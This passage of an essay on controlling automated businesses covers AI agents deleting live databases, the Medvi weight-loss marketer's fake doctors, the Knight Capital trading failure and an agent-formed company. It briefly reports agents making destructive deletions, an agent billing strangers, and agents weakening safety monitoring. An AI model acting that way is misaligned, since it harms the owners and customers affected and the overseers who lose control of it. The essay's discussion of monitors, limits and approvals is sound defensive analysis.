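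Narrow permissions can prevent these deletions. An agent that holds only a staging key cannot delete the live database, even if it badly misunderstands its task. But the restrictions need constant upkeep. Anthropic notes that a sandbox, a closed environment for an agent, needs new settings for each new capability, and that jobs requiring network access break the isolation. Someone in a hurry will be tempted to issue one key with full access. Keys that expire soon after use reduce the danger of forgotten ones, and Railway now offers a connection for agents that works this way.

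Delayed deletion costs the provider little, since it only has to store the data for two more days, but a customer who wants personal data erased quickly also has to wait. Recovery depends on somebody noticing the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but if the data had been deleted on a Friday afternoon at a firm that closed for the weekend, the 48-hour window would have expired before anyone found out on Monday. The delay also doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites correct records with wrong ones. To recover the correct records, a firm needs older backups that the agent's credentials cannot access.

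Automated tests can keep up with the volume of code because they run the same way on every change. People still have to maintain them, and if the same agent writes the program and its tests, one misunderstanding can cause errors in both. Tests probably would not have prevented either deletion, because both agents sent commands directly to live systems rather than releasing faulty code. Tests are more useful for catching faulty releases, such as the one at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

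A separate automated check can examine the commands themselves. In Anthropic's experiment, its check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. It still let through 116 of 1,053, and Anthropic advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The agent must also be unable to alter the check. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

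That leaves human approval for steps that nobody can undo. Fewer requests save reviewers' attention, but that is not enough, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Crane proposes a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. Railway can also collect proposed changes and show them together before any takes effect, so the reviewer sees something closer to a plan. Both methods slow the work down, and an agent that needs approval overnight will have to wait until someone is awake.

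The owner also has to know which steps are irreversible. Lemkin believed a deletion was permanent when he could reverse it, and Crane's backups disappeared along with the original. Each could have found this out beforehand by deleting a test database and trying to restore it.

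## Marketing at scale with two employees: the telehealth seller Medvi

Medvi sells weight-loss drugs online in the United States. In 2025, its first full year, it made $401 million in sales with two employees, its founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother Elliot. In April 2026, a reporter found more than 5,000 live advertisements for Medvi, many of them in the names of doctors who do not seem to exist. A false advertisement can run for months because it looks like a success to the seller, whereas the owner of PocketOS knew within minutes that his database was gone.

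### Two employees and many contractors

The *New York Times* profiled Medvi on April 2, 2026, after checking its revenue and profit in the company's financial records. According to The Star's reprint, *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)* (2026), Gallagher built the business in two months with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, and opened it in September 2024. By the end of 2025 it had 250,000 customers and a net profit of $65 million. The often-repeated $1.8 billion figure is a sales projection for 2026, not a result or a valuation. Gallagher put sales at more than $3 million a day, or roughly $1.1 billion a year, so the projection assumed Medvi would keep growing fast.

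The count of two employees leaves out most of the people who did Medvi's work, including affiliates, who are outside marketers paid for each customer they send.

| Work | AI tools | People and outside firms |
|---|---|---|
| Software and website | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and custom agents that link the company's systems | Gallagher, later also two contract engineers |
| Advertising | Midjourney and Runway, for images and video | Media agencies and affiliates |
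| Customer service | A chatbot | Gallagher's own phone, later OpenLoop and CareValidate |
| Accounts | AI accounting tools at first | Later an accounting firm |
| Doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance | None reported | OpenLoop and CareValidate |

OpenLoop Health and CareValidate provide most of what an online drug seller needs, including doctors who can write prescriptions. Medvi used them for this and handled the branding and selling itself. Much of the work AI did for Medvi was therefore in marketing, where a false statement doesn't stop anything from working.

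Gallagher directed all of this. He chose the products and worked on the company for most of his waking hours. He told the *Times*, "It's not an AI company, but I did it with AI." Because a person made the main operating decisions, Medvi was neither fully automated nor an AI-run business like Luna's shop. It is still a useful case because AI tools and contractors multiplied its output while only one or two people remained in charge.

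The chatbot sometimes made up prices. Gallagher honoured them, which avoided a dispute over whether a company is bound by what its AI tells customers. When customers asked for a person, the chatbot transferred them to his mobile phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls before moving them to his partners' systems. No owner of a growing company could have kept answering every call, but he had learned directly from them what customers were unhappy about.

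### The warning letter, the photos and the doctors

Medvi's main products are compounded versions of semaglutide and tirzepatide, the active ingredients of brand-name drugs such as Wegovy and Zepbound. Compounded drugs are mixed by pharmacies and are not approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Federal law generally bars pharmacies from copying approved drugs but makes exceptions, for instance during shortages. The FDA had declared the shortages of both drugs over by February 2025, and many sellers then switched to "personalized" formulas with added ingredients such as vitamin B12.

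On February 20, 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi", according to Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*. The agency said that the website medvi.io falsely suggested Medvi compounded the drugs itself, and that the phrase "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" falsely implied FDA approval or evaluation. It threatened seizure or an injunction if Medvi did not correct the violations. The letter is a regulator's accusation and not a court's finding. It was one of 30 that the FDA published on March 3, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*.

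The evidence about the photographs is stronger because anyone can compare the pictures. Harrison Dupré, in *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation of a Sleazy AI Startup*, describes how Futurism traced Medvi's before-and-after images in May 2025. The pictures of "Michael P", who had supposedly lost 48 pounds on the drugs, were of a Reddit user who had lost weight in the mid-2010s after giving up alcohol. Someone had altered his face. A doctor whom Medvi listed as a partner told Futurism he had nothing to do with the company.

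Gallagher acknowledged the altered photos to the *Times*, which reported that he had since replaced them with pictures of real customers. But an archived copy of Medvi's site from March 2026 shows "Michael P", "Sandra K" and "Melissa C" again, with entirely different bodies. AI very likely made these pictures, judging by errors such as Sandra's fingers merging into her phone.

The 5,000 results came from a search of Meta's public library of advertisements that Buntz ran on April 3. One advertiser called itself "Professor Albust Dongledore". Another, "Dr. Robert Whitworth", gave an address in Montana that does not appear to exist. Business Insider traced a third advertiser to an Angolan phone number and a page that had once belonged to a gospel musician. After its reporters contacted Gallagher, the number of active advertisements fell to about 2,800.

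### Gallagher's reply

Gallagher told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising ran through affiliates. He said in a statement on April 8 that medvi.io belonged to an affiliate, that its text was out of date, and that his company had "never received a letter from the FDA". He also said that he had only recently learned of advertisements with what might be AI-generated doctors, and that Medvi now prohibited them.

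Some of this may be true, but the statement leaves much unexplained. The letter carried Medvi's name and email address. Harrison Dupré's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* found that medvi.org, which the company calls its real site, had shown the same Medvi-branded bottles in December 2025. After the statement, one of the site's pages still displayed AI-generated doctors in Medvi lab coats. Its fine print also included a warning that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors", which suggests the company knew about them.

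If affiliates placed 30% of the advertising, Medvi or its agencies placed the other 70%. It is still unclear which group was responsible for the invented doctors, since Gallagher's figure does not show who ran which advertisement.

An affiliate might invent a doctor because a marketer paid per customer earns nothing from an honest advertisement that fails to sell. *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) draws on court filings to describe a September 2024 contract that paid a Canadian marketing firm, The Offer, a fee for every customer it delivered. The Offer says it brought Medvi tens of millions of dollars in revenue a month.

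Other accusations against Medvi rest on plaintiffs' allegations. A class action filed in March 2026 accuses the company of profiting from affiliates' spam emails with falsified sender details. It seeks $1,000 per email for at least 100,000 people, which would total at least $100 million. Two people sued over unwanted text messages. One withdrew the case, and in the other Medvi denied sending unlawful texts. Another suit accuses OpenLoop and a pharmacy of selling tirzepatide tablets that the body cannot absorb. The plaintiff bought the tablets through Medvi, but Medvi is not a defendant.

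### How testing can favour false claims

An AI agent can write a thousand versions of an ad, show each to a small audience and spend more on those that sell. Suppose a tenth of the ads in the first batch make a false health claim, perhaps because the model guessed or imitated a competitor. Suppose also that a false ad is four times as likely as a true one to survive a round of testing, since it can promise more. The agent then writes the next batch as variations on the survivors.

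False advertisements start at 10% of the total, or odds of 1 to 9. Their share rises to 31% (4 to 9) after one round, 64% (16 to 9) after two and 88% (64 to 9) after three. The fourfold advantage is invented, and a smaller one would slow the growth. But the share keeps growing as long as false claims sell even slightly better, without anyone having to decide to lie. The agent sees clicks and sales, which don't show whether a claim is true.

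Sales figures come in within hours, but corrections arrive much later. A customer may need a month or two to conclude that a drug isn't working. The FDA found the violations on medvi.io in December 2025 and wrote about them on February 20, at least 51 days later. Medvi as a whole averaged $1.1 million in sales a day in 2025, and at that rate it would have sold about $56 million of products in that time. An owner could tell the agent to count only sales that customers haven't reversed after 60 days, but that would slow the tests, and people who still believe a false claim don't ask for refunds.

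None of the reporting shows that Medvi had an agent selecting advertisements in this way. Affiliates who earn a fee per customer can produce the same result by hand, because each of them drops ads that don't sell, though AI makes each attempt cheaper.

A small staff does not explain the false claims either. Hims & Hers, a competitor with 2,442 employees, received an FDA letter in September 2025 about almost the same phrase, "Same active ingredient as Ozempic and Wegovy", according to MedShadow. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, sued Hims & Hers over privacy and billing. The company calls the FTC's claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*).

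Larger companies' advertising has also featured invented doctors. Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, reports that seven news organisations analysed more than 30,000 Meta advertisements and found over 70 fake health experts promoting diet apps and supplements. They traced the promotions to Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian group that spent more than €200 million on marketing in 2025.

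The number of employees matters more for finding the faults. One person spending three minutes on each of 5,000 advertisements would need 250 hours to read them all, which is more than six weeks of full-time work. By then the marketers would have replaced many of them.

### Checking claims instead of advertisements

A company can reduce this review work by approving claims instead of whole advertisements. If it approves 40 claims about its products, agents may test thousands of pictures and layouts with those claims but may not add new ones. This excludes false claims before testing starts.

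A list of banned phrases is easier to write than a list of approved sentences, but much weaker. The FDA's 2025 letter to Hims & Hers also objected to "Clinically proven ingredients". In June 2026 the agency sent 25 more letters to telehealth companies. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports that some of these companies had described their products as clinically *studied* ingredients. A filter for the old phrase would have let the new one through, but an approved list would have held it. Such a list does not cover photographs, though, and a before-and-after picture also makes a health claim.

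A check before publication can deal with some of those. Software could hold any advertisement that shows a doctor until someone enters a licence number that matches the public register, which would have stopped "Professor Dongledore". It could also hold any patient photo until a signed release is on file. But affiliates publish through their own accounts, so their work never reaches the company's software.

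Medvi did have leverage over its affiliates, though, because it paid them. It fell out with The Offer after a rival bought that firm, and within days of a disputed invoice, Medvi removed the code that counted The Offer's customers. It could presumably have done the same to any affiliate that used an unapproved advertisement.

To find such advertisements, the company would have to sample those that are live. Meta's public ad library includes affiliates' advertisements too. If one advertisement in ten shows an invented doctor, a random sample of 30 will include at least one about 96% of the time, and reading 30 takes an hour and a half. Sampling is poor at finding rare faults. If five of 5,000 advertisements were bad, the same sample would include one about 3% of the time. Sampling also finds an advertisement only after customers have seen it, and removing it may achieve little. Reset Tech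 (2024) found that Meta and Google often removed deceptive health advertisements but left the advertisers' accounts active, so they could launch the advertisements again.

Someone also has to decide which health claims are true. A named person with medical training could examine 40 claims properly, but asking the same person to sign 5,000 advertisements would lead to the sort of habitual approval that Anthropic measured among programmers. It isn't obvious who had this job at Medvi. Gallagher relied on OpenLoop and CareValidate for compliance, while OpenLoop argued in court that Medvi's site controlled its own messages to customers, so each could believe that the other was checking. Of the four controls, I would put the approved list and the signature first, since sampling and automatic checks need a standard to check against.

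### An owner with an address

The FDA was able to send its letter to a company in Newark, Delaware, with a founder, a bank account and drugs the agency could threaten to seize. A customer who tried to complain to "Dr. Whitworth" in Montana would have reached nobody, but every sale "Dr. Whitworth" brought in went through Medvi's checkout.

Finding the owner could still take work. The November 2025 lawsuit over the tirzepatide tablets described Medvi, a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, as having "no publicly available information regarding its ownership or management". Silverman and the partner newsrooms needed corporate records and former employees to trace Kilo's advertisements through dozens of companies to its headquarters in Vilnius.

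Having an address where regulators can reach a company does not prevent false advertising, and Gallagher disputed that the FDA's letter was even meant for his company. Promotion also continued elsewhere in the market. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes AI-generated women weeping in TikTok promotions for weight-loss apps in October. *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that at a health conference in November, supporters of compounding argued that it lowers prices and widens access, while experts raised serious concerns.

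An identifiable owner can be penalized personally. In July 2025 the telehealth company NextMed and its principals settled FTC charges over fake testimonials and misleading weight-loss claims. The order binds both the company and its principals and requires them to pay $150,000, as McDowell and Ferretti (2025) explain in *The FTC Takes a Shot at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing*. In March 2026 a Los Angeles judge let The Offer attach Gallagher's own assets for a debt of about $1.06 million, because he had personally guaranteed Medvi's payments to the firm. That case concerned unpaid invoices, not health claims.

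## Trading losses in 45 minutes: Knight Capital and the rule on market access

On the morning of August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program was ordinary software following fixed instructions, not modern AI. The incident is still the best-documented case of an automated business acting faster than its supervisors could respond, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated it and published what the staff could have seen and what they did.

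Knight had plenty of staff. It had 1,418 employees in 21 locations, according to The New York Times (2012), and accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

### The server that a technician missed

Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The SEC traced the failure to SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges.

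The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new program for small investors on August 1, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the missed server.

The missed server still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's original order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop, and did not retest it. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the setting started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The old code had done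 no harm for nine years, which is probably why nobody thought about it.

The first signs came 89 minutes before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A repair before the market opened would have cost almost nothing.

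After the market opened at 9:30, while handling 212 small customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades, almost 19,000 for each order and nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The share price of one company, Wizzard Software, rose from $3.50 to more than $14 (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

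### $10 million a minute

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes comes to about $10.2 million a minute. Nobody at Knight could have seen this figure on a screen that morning, because it is an average calculated afterwards.

Knight lost most of the money after people knew that something was wrong. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening. The exchange contacted Knight "within minutes", according to *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012), and a press report quoted by Slashdot puts the call at about 9:35. At the average rate, Knight would have lost about $50 million in the first five minutes and about $400 million in the next 40. The later share was probably even larger, since trading volume across the exchange did not peak until 9:58.

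Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares were coming from, because the shares were piling up in an account that also held positions from other sources. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring tool did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Without knowing the cause, staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They reasonably suspected the new code, which had launched that day, and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. But Power Peg was on those servers too, and they began to place unwanted orders, as the eighth was already doing.

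Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Traders elsewhere were baffled, because firms like Knight typically have a single command that halts trading. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some strategies, which took effect when losses passed a limit, but Knight had not put one on SMARS.

A crude automatic stop would have been enough. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a stop at the account's $2 million limit would have acted almost at once. Even a limit 50 times higher, at $100 million, would have stopped the orders after about 41 seconds at that rate. A loss of 7% of that position, the same share Knight eventually lost, would have been about $7 million. The stop would have worked without identifying Power Peg, which the staff could have looked for after the orders had stopped.

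### The rule Knight was already under

The SEC had required automatic limits of this kind before Knight failed. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply during 2011. The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, about 1,375 firms by the estimate in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The same document gives the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each worth $6,000. If staff take two minutes to notice, less than a twentieth of the time Knight's program ran, the faulty program will have placed orders worth $720 million.

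The table sets the main requirements, from the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), beside what the SEC found at Knight.

| Requirement | When it takes effect | What Knight had |
|---|---|---|
| Reject orders that would break a preset credit or capital limit | Before each order leaves | No automatic stop for the firm as a whole |
| Reject orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates | Before each order leaves | Checks on orders entering SMARS, too few on those leaving it |
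| Send trade reports to surveillance staff immediately | Reports arrive at once, people need minutes | A monitoring tool without alarms |
| Review the controls and document the review | At least once a year | Reviews that never considered a fault in SMARS |
| Have the chief executive certify that the controls comply | Once a year | A certificate with the wrong wording |

Software can apply the limits thousands of times a second, but it cannot be held responsible for setting them too high. The yearly review and the certificate are meant to make particular people responsible for the limits, though both are far too slow to stop a bad order. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker may check an order by hand only if people handle the whole trade by hand. If any electronic system is involved, the check must be automatic.

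The broker must also keep "direct and exclusive control" of the limits. Some brokers used to let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, with no checks. The broker was legally responsible for those trades but might not have known about them. Under the rule, a customer may add stricter limits, but it may not loosen the broker's limits or supply the software that enforces them, because it would then "in effect, police" itself.

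FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry's self-regulator, describes firms that still set limits at unreasonable levels or rely on a vendor's tool without understanding it. As some brokers had feared, the checks slowed trading, and some strategies that depended on speed left the market. But *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* found that shares became easier to trade as a result.

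### Nine signatures

Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and all believed that the firm complied.

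If the certificate had been worded correctly, it would have been false, because Knight's controls broke the rule. The signatures were based on a review that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without checking whether others could send faulty orders.

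When the SEC consulted on the rule, some commenters wanted a compliance officer or an outside firm to sign the certification. The SEC insisted on the chief executive or an equivalent officer. I think it was right, because a compliance officer can report a missing control but may not have the power to pay for it or delay a launch. But the value of the signature depends on the review behind it, and a chief executive who reads a summary from eight colleagues is in much the same position as an owner who reads an agent's weekly report.

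The SEC's case, its first under the rule, named only the company. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant (SEC, 2013). During the 45 minutes, it had lost that much about every 70 seconds on average. Existing shareholders lost far more than the penalty, because Knight survived by giving up a 73% stake in return for a $400 million rescue, as Advanced Trading reported.

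### Limits for AI agents

The nearest equivalent to Knight's software would be an AI agent that trades shares by itself. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* that traders don't expect such agents soon. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but warns that this could change quickly. Breeden also considers it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action.

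The market access rule would already cover such an agent if it traded shares through an American broker, because the rule's limits apply to every order, whether a person or a machine produces it. Rules written for a particular kind of technology can leave gaps. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) notes that the US Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on banks' use of models does not cover agentic AI.

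Hard limits also work on AI traders in simulation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested 400 simulated agents on three models. Fixed limits, combined with fast rules that replace the language model during a shock, removed the crashes that the agents had caused or made worse. A simulated market is a limited test. According to the study, when many agents hold the same share, an agent that breaks its limit should stop trading and keep the share, because a forced sale could push the price down further. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the research, found that papers often mention limits and kill switches but rarely specify them well enough for others to reproduce.

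An online shop can use the same controls. It would lose far less than Knight's $10 million a minute, but its owner may take much longer than 45 minutes to notice a fault. An advertising agent that wastes $5 a minute from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, costs the shop $18,000. A cap of $200 a day that the agent cannot change would limit the loss to a few hundred dollars without the owner having to intervene.

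The ban on customers policing themselves can be extended to agents too. An agent such as Skyfall's Steve would then be allowed to tighten its own limits but not loosen them. FINRA also recommends that firms document temporary limit increases and reverse them afterwards.

The most useful idea for a small firm may be to compare the orders leaving a system with those that entered it, a check that Knight lacked. The Bottleneck Labs agent that billed strangers sent 50 invoices when there were no customer orders, and a program that compared the two numbers could have held back the first invoice.

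### What a small online company lacks

A broker's mistakes are unusually easy to measure because every order has a size and a price, which can be compared with the current market price. By contrast, a numerical limit would not catch an unlawful job offer at $10 an hour or an invented doctor in an advertisement. A firm can cap the number of advertisements to limit how far a false claim spreads, but the claim would still be false.

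A broker also has its own reason to want the limits. Knight bore most of the loss, though some other traders got worse prices because of Knight. *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* (Bashur and Eckert, 2021) puts fines under the market access rule at about $80 million in its first ten years, and Knight lost that much in about eight minutes. Even without the rule, a sensible broker would install an automatic stop after seeing what happened to Knight. A seller whose agent misleads customers may gain from it, so regulators can rely much less on the seller's own interest to prevent it.

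It is also hard to find someone to enforce the limits. Brokers have to register, and examiners can ask them why they chose each limit. A small online company usually has no similar registration, and nobody outside it asks to see its controls. It may not have a separate chief executive either, so the person certifying the limits would be the one who set them and may have forgotten to test them. Compliance is also a lot of work for one person. The SEC estimated that maintaining a broker's system in-house would take about 115 hours a year, and one commenter expected an outside vendor to charge over $1 million a year.

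A payment company could take the broker's place, since the shop cannot trade without it. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton (2025) suggests that payment firms could cap what agents spend and cut off their access in an emergency. They could also ask the owner for a short yearly statement of the most the agent can spend in a day, who can raise that limit, and when someone last tested the off switch. Even this would require an owner who answers messages, and Tally's owner had stopped answering them on day 2.

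## An agent with a tax number and a bank account: Manfred and ClawBank

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that an agent called Manfred had formed a US company by itself and had obtained a federal tax number, an insured bank account and a crypto wallet. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, believes Manfred was the first AI agent to start and complete the formation of its own company, according to a statement quoted in Griffin's *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (2026). A post on Manfred's X account read, "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent," as da Costa reports in *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*.

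Most of the steps Manfred took require a person's name, even if software fills in the forms. If a company could complete these steps without a human, a bank that wanted to question its owner would have nobody to ask.

### Whose name is on the forms

The first step was to register the company with a state. JBizNews identifies it as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio. The owners of an LLC, or limited liability company, normally don't have to pay its debts. Ohio requires the company's name, the signature of someone authorised to form it, and a statutory agent, which is a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers for the company. The state doesn't ask who owns the company on the form, so a registration without an owner's name is ordinary in Ohio and doesn't show whether a human was involved.

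The tax form is stricter. To get an Employer Identification Number, a company files Form SS-4 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The form must name a "responsible party", and BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) explains that this must be a human who has their own taxpayer number and ultimate control over the company. Manfred has no such number, so either the form named a person, probably Conder, or it contained something the IRS would consider false. Manfred received the number in seconds through the IRS's online portal, according to Redwerk's *Responsibility Gap*, but the portal is just as fast for people, so the speed doesn't show whether the form named one.

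The bank should also have asked for a name, because US banks must identify and verify anyone who owns at least a quarter of a company that opens an account, and at least one person who controls it. The published terms of Increase (2026), a banking platform with no known link to ClawBank, make every business account subject to such checks. The term "FDIC-insured", which ClawBank's supporters repeat, means that a federal fund repays depositors if the bank fails, and has no bearing on who runs the account.

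Only the crypto wallet needs no human name. Anyone can create one with free software, and whoever holds its secret key controls the money. The owner usually has to give a name when converting the crypto into dollars, because exchanges and banks have to identify their customers. Conder said that Manfred could already move money between the wallet and its bank account.

### Did a human take part?

Published accounts disagree about whether a human helped form the company. BlockEden.xyz writes that no human signed the founding documents, but then gives legal reasons to doubt it. Claw Times states that an AI agent can form a company as long as a human co-signs the first filing, but also that the company belongs to the agent itself. US law does not recognise software as an owner, though some lawyers have theories about companies with no human members. Boorghani's *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First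 Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, an otherwise enthusiastic article, mentions a human "only at the original filing step", which is the step where humans supposedly played no part.

The timing of the bank account is also unclear. Boorghani says it opened on the day of the company's filing, while JBizNews reports that Manfred's manifesto mentioned a bank account before the company existed in Ohio. If the manifesto was accurate, someone else must have held the account at first, perhaps Conder or his firm, Fraction Software.

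Rentier Digital's blog post *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* gives the most specific answer, which is that Conder signed as the company's legal guarantor and would be liable for its debts, but it cites no source. Forming an LLC does not make anyone its guarantor, and people often form one to avoid personal liability for the company's debts. Conder would owe those debts only if he had separately promised to pay them, as Medvi's founder did with one of his suppliers.

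The evidence fits a modest version of the claim, in which an agent filled in the forms and dealt with the websites while a person's identity met the legal requirements. That is still new and saves a good deal of work, but the evidence does not support the claim that no human took part. ClawBank could settle the question by publishing the tax form with the private numbers blacked out. The company said, in a statement quoted by BlockEden.xyz, that ownership and tax rules still apply "where required".

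### What Manfred has done since

In May, Conder expected Manfred to begin trading crypto by the end of the month. ClawBank has since released a product for continuous trading and tools that let agents message each other and pool their money. It also sells company formation, including a tax number. The public accounts of Manfred show no trading profit and no revenue.

On June 18, ClawBank and a partner, Shodai, announced that two of ClawBank's incorporated agents had signed a contract with each other for a logo. The announcement did not make clear whether Manfred was one of them. The agents negotiated the price and deadline and signed a document that a court could read, linked to software that pays automatically once the buyer accepts the work. Unchained quotes Conder as saying the deal was not a scripted demo. He gave the agents a single goal, to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell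 something," and they chose what the deal would be.

Nobody has reported a fault in Manfred's company, but this is weak evidence of good conduct because the company has done little that a customer could complain about. If the logo had been unusable, the buyer could have sued the seller's company, but both firms came from the same platform and had little reason to quarrel. An outside customer who sued would face problems that Boorghani raises, such as whose testimony a court would take and what happens if the model behind the agent changes between signing the contract and doing the work.

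### Meow's four questions

Meow, a financial technology company in San Francisco, sells a similar service and is much clearer about the human's role. It introduced banking for AI agents in April 2026 and added company formation on May 28. A customer pastes a prompt into an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, and the agent forms the company, opens the account, issues a card and sends the first invoice.

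The customer answers four questions, about the company's type, state, name and beneficial owner. The beneficial owner then proves their identity through Plaid, an identity-checking service. The process takes about fifteen minutes, according to *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026). Meow's partner, Grasshopper Bank, holds the money.

Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in March that AI agents could not open bank accounts because they would fail the identity check. Rentier Digital treats Manfred's account, opened 53 days later, as an answer to him. But at Meow, the agent does the paperwork and a human passes the identity check, which suggests that Armstrong was right about the check.

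This gives the bank a real name, but the bank checks identity only once. It can therefore know who opened an account without knowing whether that person knew about a later transfer. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) quotes two industry leaders who pointed out that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer.

### One company per agent

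Crawford recommends that anyone running two or more agents in production give each its own LLC, owned by a parent company. Owners have good reasons to do this. It simplifies bookkeeping, and an attacker who hijacks one agent can drain only that agent's account. A customer who sues over an agent's mistake can also normally reach only the money in that agent's company.

That third advantage comes at the customer's expense. Suppose an agent's company collects $40,000 for goods that turn out to be faulty, and passes $38,000 up to its parent before customers demand $15,000 in refunds. The remaining $2,000 would pay them about 13 cents on the dollar. A court can sometimes make the parent pay, for instance if the owner mixed the companies' money, but a customer who is owed $60 won't hire a lawyer to pursue that. Human owners have used the same structure for decades, but Crawford's point is that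 setting it up used to take weeks and a lot of money, and now takes fifteen minutes.

A longer chain also makes the owner harder to find. If the parent belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands, the customer has to check a second foreign register, which may not be open to the public. Several records may contain the owner's name, but the customer can't freely consult them.

| Record | What it contains | Who can see it |
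|---|---|---|
| State company register | The company's name and its agent for legal papers, often no owner | Anyone |
| IRS file | The responsible party | The IRS, with narrow exceptions |
| Bank's file | The main owners and a person in control | The bank, and courts or investigators that demand it |
| Federal ownership register | Usually nothing on companies formed in the US | Mainly investigators |
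| Blockchain | Wallet addresses and payments, no names | Anyone |

The federal register was meant to fill this gap, at least for investigators. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to report anyone who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. In March 2025 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that runs the register, issued an interim rule exempting companies formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report their owners, except those who were American. BlockEden.xyz lists the Act among Manfred's legal problems, but under the 2025 rule an Ohio company did not have to report its owner to FinCEN, whether that was Conder or someone else.

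The bank's file is therefore the most useful record, but it can go out of date. The person it names may have lent their name to someone else for a fee, moved abroad or died. An agent that pays its own server bills from the company's account can still keep trading, and if it sends its earnings to a crypto wallet, the bank sees only the transfer to that wallet. Money is then moving with no reachable person behind it, even though every form was correct when it was filed.

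In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a register of AI agents because courts need a way to identify who is responsible and to make sure there is money to pay for harm. A register would spare the customer much of the search for the responsible person. It would have the same weakness as the bank's file unless someone regularly checked that the named person still responded.

### Limits on payments

Banks have reacted to agents in opposite ways. In October 2026, four of the biggest US banks began turning away outside AI agents that log in as the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Such agents may see accounts but can't move money on their own. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026) lists the banks' concerns as unauthorised transactions, security and who pays when something goes wrong. Yang's *How Smaller Banks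 Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* reports that smaller banks are letting agents in. Ant International, a payments group, took a middle course in September with a business account that agents can use under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026).

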